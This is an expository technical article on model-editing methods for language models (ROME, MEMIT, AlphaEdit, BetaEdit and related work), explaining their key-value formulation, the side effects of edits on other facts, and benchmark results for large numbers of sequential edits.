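The best-known editing methods treat an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector of the layer's neuron activations, and the value is v = Wk, where W is the layer's output matrix. When the model reads "Space Needle", k identifies the subject, and v adds information about it, such as its location, to the residual stream.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found evidence for this picture in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the subject's name to disrupt the model's recall, then restored one internal activation at a time. Restoring an MLP output in the middle layers at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the layers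 this search identifies aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one fact in one layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after a set of short random texts, and average the layer's MLP neurons at the name's last token. This gives the key k₁.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
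3. Change W so that it maps k₁ to v₁.

Many matrices satisfy the last step. Let r = v₁ − Wk₁ be the required change in the value. Adding raᵀ to W changes the output for any key k by r(a·k), so every vector a with a·k₁ = 1 stores the new fact. ROME picks the one that disturbs ordinary keys least, by minimising the average of (a·k)² over text from Wikipedia. This average equals aᵀCa, where C is the average of kkᵀ, also called the second-moment matrix. At the minimum, Ca is proportional to k₁, which gives

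W → W + r(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

C serves as the covariance matrix here, so C⁻¹k₁ has the same form as a linear probe's filter. A ROME edit uses this filter to read the subject and writes the new value along r.

In 7,500 tests of inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 75% of cases after editing, compared with 78% before.

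### The side effect on another key

Now take a second fact with key k₂. The edit adds r(a·k₂) to its value, so it carries over the proportion

p = (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

Suppose k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Replacing C with the identity matrix ignores how keys vary together and gives p = 0.6, so the second fact receives 60% of a change meant for the first.

If k₂ is common in the data, C might be I + 9k₂k₂ᵀ. Its inverse is I − 0.9k₂k₂ᵀ, so C⁻¹k₁ = (0.676, −0.432) and p = 0.06/0.676, or about 0.09. The vector a is now (1, −0.64) instead of (1, 0), so the edit changes the second neuron's outgoing weights even though k₁ doesn't activate that neuron. This cancels most of the change that k₂ would otherwise receive through the first neuron, much as the noise-only neuron helped the probe in the earlier example.

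The cancellation reduces the side effect on common keys but can increase it on rare ones. The value of a rare key at (0.6, −0.8) would change by 60% of the edit with the identity matrix, but by 111% with C. The side effect also depends on which fact we edit. Editing k₂ changes the value of k₁ by 60% of the edit, even with the correct C.

ROME takes the key from the subject's name alone, so the Space Needle's location and its height share a key, and p = 1. No choice of C can separate identical keys, so only the choice of v₁ can protect the other facts about the same subject.

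### Knowledge neurons

The editing approach that treats facts as most separate assigns each one to a few neurons of its own. Dai and colleagues proposed it in 2022, arguing that a fact occupies two to five "knowledge neurons". Their search, as described in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), scores each MLP neuron by its activation times the gradient of the answer's probability, averaged as the neuron moves from zero to its natural value. It keeps the neurons that score highly across most prompts for the same fact. Setting them to zero made the correct answer less likely and left most other answers nearly unchanged.

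If an edit changes only the outgoing weights of neuron i, a is zero everywhere except at i. The proportion of the edit that carries over to another fact is then that fact's activation of neuron i divided by the edited fact's activation of it. In the example, this proportion is 0.6 for the first neuron, and the edit can't use the second neuron to cancel it. Editing a single neuron is therefore safe only if other facts don't activate it.

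Editing knowledge neurons has worked poorly in practice. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that these edits made the new answer more likely than the true one in 29% of cases, only slightly above the 22% before any edit. Accuracy on similar subjects also fell by five points. Dai and colleagues developed the method on BERT, a different kind of model, but Niu and colleagues found that the edits rarely changed BERT's top answer either.

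Niu and colleagues also applied the same search to grammar, and it traced whether a determiner is singular ("this") or plural ("these") to two neurons in BERT, as neatly as it had localised facts. Finding a few influential neurons is therefore weak evidence that they store a fact. Niu and colleagues extend this criticism to ROME. A model edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, but ROME's edits fail such tests.

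*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although neurons that stored particular facts should differ between answers such as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the neurons route information rather than store it. The sample is small, but this explanation also fits the neuron in Llama-3.1 8B that switched answers from capitals to states across many questions.

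Facts can also be stored redundantly. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) finds groups of neurons in which any one neuron is enough to express a fact, so editing one could leave the old answer available through the others.

Researchers still edit stored facts by changing individual neurons. For example, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects separate neurons for each token of an answer. However, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that editing learned features erases private information better than editing neurons.

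### How much real facts overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when someone applies ROME's formula repeatedly. After n edits, the value of an unrelated fact has changed by

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where pᵢ is the proportion carried over from edit i. To guarantee no change, every pᵢ must be zero.

They express this condition geometrically by whitening the keys, which means multiplying them by C^(−1/2) so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. For whitened keys u₁ and u₂, p = (u₁·u₂)/(u₁·u₁), so lossless editing requires the whitened keys to be orthogonal. The keys for all subjects can't be orthogonal if there are more subjects than MLP neurons in the layer, and a layer of Llama-3 8B has 14,336 neurons.

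Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 13B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that weren't. They call this knowledge superposition, by analogy with superposition in activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the 20th-largest value between different facts was 0.61. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 14 values were 1.00, and the next largest was 0.13.

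The pairs with a value of 1.00 in GPT-J include Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to related knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives no information from earlier tokens and can't distinguish names that end in the same token. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name, so these extreme cases are weak evidence about a typical edit.

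Overlap seems to decrease with model size. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models tended to have higher kurtosis, a measure of how sharply the values of p peak at zero relative to their tails. But kurtosis doesn't measure the average overlap, because doubling every value of p would leave it unchanged. Architecture also matters, since the Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than some much smaller models.

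Even small overlaps can matter over many edits. Suppose every pᵢ has size 0.01 and the required changes are equally large but point in unrelated directions. After 100 edits, an unrelated value has typically changed by a tenth of the size of one required change, and after 10,000 edits by its full size. If all the changes point the same way, 10,000 edits shift the value by 100 times that size.

When Hu and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also finds a gradual decline followed by a sudden collapse. This may be partly because ROME estimates C once, from ordinary text, so later edits give no extra protection to the facts that earlier edits changed.

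### Solving many edits at once

Suppose each value is a single number, and we want to raise the values of k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) by 1 each, using the identity matrix for C. Editing k₁ first adds (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the second value by 0.6. Raising the second value by the remaining 0.4 adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which brings the first value's total increase to 1.24. Solving for both edits together gives the update (1, 0.5), which raises each value by exactly 1.

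MEMIT, from Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applies this idea to thousands of facts. Let the columns of K be the keys to edit and the columns of R the required changes. MEMIT looks for the change Δ to W that minimises

‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where K₀ contains the keys of existing knowledge. The solution is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ.

Nobody has a list of everything the model knows, so MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, typically with λ = 15,000. The term KKᵀ accounts for overlaps among the new facts. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

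When MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the new answer became more likely than the true one in 99% of cases, and in 89% when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects, the true answer was more likely in 74% of cases, down from 84% before editing. ROME generalised better to rephrased questions for small numbers of edits, but it had begun to degrade by 32 edits and scored about 50% on all three measures after 10,000. The comparison doesn't show how much of MEMIT's advantage comes from solving the edits together, because ROME also differs in changing only one layer. MEMIT did almost as well on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

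### Keeping edits out of occupied directions

Facts become outdated at different times, so users may need to edit a model repeatedly. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect existing knowledge by allowing weight changes only along directions that the keys for that knowledge don't use. If Δ is the weight change and K₀ contains those keys, then the edited layer returns the same values for them when ΔK₀ = 0.

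In the two-neuron example, a must be at right angles to k₂ to protect it completely, which gives a = (1, −0.75) and p = 0. The ROME solution approaches this one as k₂ becomes more common. The rare key at (0.6, −0.8) now receives 120% of the edit. If k₁ and k₂ pointed in the same direction, the edit would be impossible.

AlphaEdit estimates the occupied directions from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia. It computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and builds a projection P that keeps only those with eigenvalues below 0.01. It then minimises

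‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

and adds ΔP to the weights. The second term protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ, and the third keeps the change small.

The table shows results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, in percent.

| Model and method | New answer ahead | Also when rephrased | True answer ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, unedited | 8 | 11 | 89 |
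| Llama-3 8B, MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16 | 19 | 83 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 100 | 96 | 75 |

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same scores for AlphaEdit. But the method doesn't preserve everything, since accuracy on similar subjects fell by 21 points in Llama.

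One reason is that real keys usually leave no direction completely unused, so K₀K₀ᵀ has no zero eigenvalues and AlphaEdit has to treat small ones as zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much this changes the values of preserved keys and found that the change grew with every edit and often exceeded MEMIT's.

The projection may also contribute much less than its theory suggests. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3 8B it removes only a few dozen directions, so it is close to the identity matrix. Turning it off barely changed the results at most values of λ, whereas raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved every result. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold to protect more directions helped preserve facts about similar subjects but made the edits less successful.

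Without the projection, AlphaEdit protects earlier edits and otherwise penalises changes to all weights equally, so it uses no information about how ordinary keys vary together. Simply treating ordinary keys as independent can therefore work about as well as the projection, at least at this scale.

Yang and colleagues improve on it with FisherEdit, another method that ignores interactions between weights. It gives each weight a penalty proportional to the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, FisherEdit averaged 88.8 over the three measures in the table, a modest gain over the 87.7 scored by both AlphaEdit and an equal penalty on all weights. Its gains over AlphaEdit were also modest on Qwen2.5 7B (2.4 points) and Olmo-3 7B (1.4 points).

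### Thousands of edits in sequence

Methods that perform similarly after 1,000 edits can behave very differently after 10,000. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding one fact at a time, which is harder than adding facts in batches. Their method, BetaEdit, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to preserved keys, to limit leakage through the imperfect projection. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers the keys of earlier edits.

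The table shows the percentage of edits for which the new answer was the model's top prediction, a stricter test than ranking above the true answer. The versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit in the table both include a penalty that protects earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5,000 | 75 | 96 | 97 |
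| GPT-J 6B | 10,000 | 27 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5,000 | 87 | 0 | 89 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73 |

A score of 0 means the model has collapsed and can no longer answer ordinary questions either. MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit in two of the three models, so the advantage Fang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit doesn't always hold. AlphaEdit lasts longer when edits are made in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan found that its performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. They also found that extensive editing weakened the model's refusals of unsafe requests.

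Protecting earlier edits seems to matter most in long sequences of edits. When Liu and colleagues removed earlier edits from the projection, Qwen3 and Llama-3 had collapsed by 10,000 edits. Adding this protection to MEMIT and two other methods kept them working for 10,000 edits. Protection probably helps because overlapping edits otherwise push the weights repeatedly in similar directions. Liu and colleagues prove that protecting earlier keys makes the total change to the weights smaller if edits never work against each other. A smaller change would also help preserve unrelated knowledge.

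Other successors also update the protected directions over time. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) recomputes them at every step while editing facts in several languages, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes a similar method called EvoEdit. But protecting more directions leaves less room for new facts. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) suggests this as one reason AlphaEdit became much less reliable when it added 10,000 facts to the small model Phi-2 in one batch.

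Even BetaEdit damages other facts. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, the model's top answer was correct for only 10% of similar subjects, down from 22% before editing. Results were much better on zsRE, a set of question-answering facts, where 97% of the edits succeeded and accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall. MEMIT's success rate on zsRE was also high, at 93%. False facts with closely related subjects are a deliberately hard test, so the collapse shown in the table may exaggerate the risk of ordinary updates.

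The benchmarks are also easy because nearly every edit has a different subject and therefore a different key. Liu and colleagues tested similar keys by taking them from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With earlier edits protected, only 55% of edits to Llama-3 succeeded after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000. When the keys came from the subject's name instead, 96% succeeded after 2,000. Several updates about the same person or company would cause the same problem, since their keys are nearly identical and p is close to 1.
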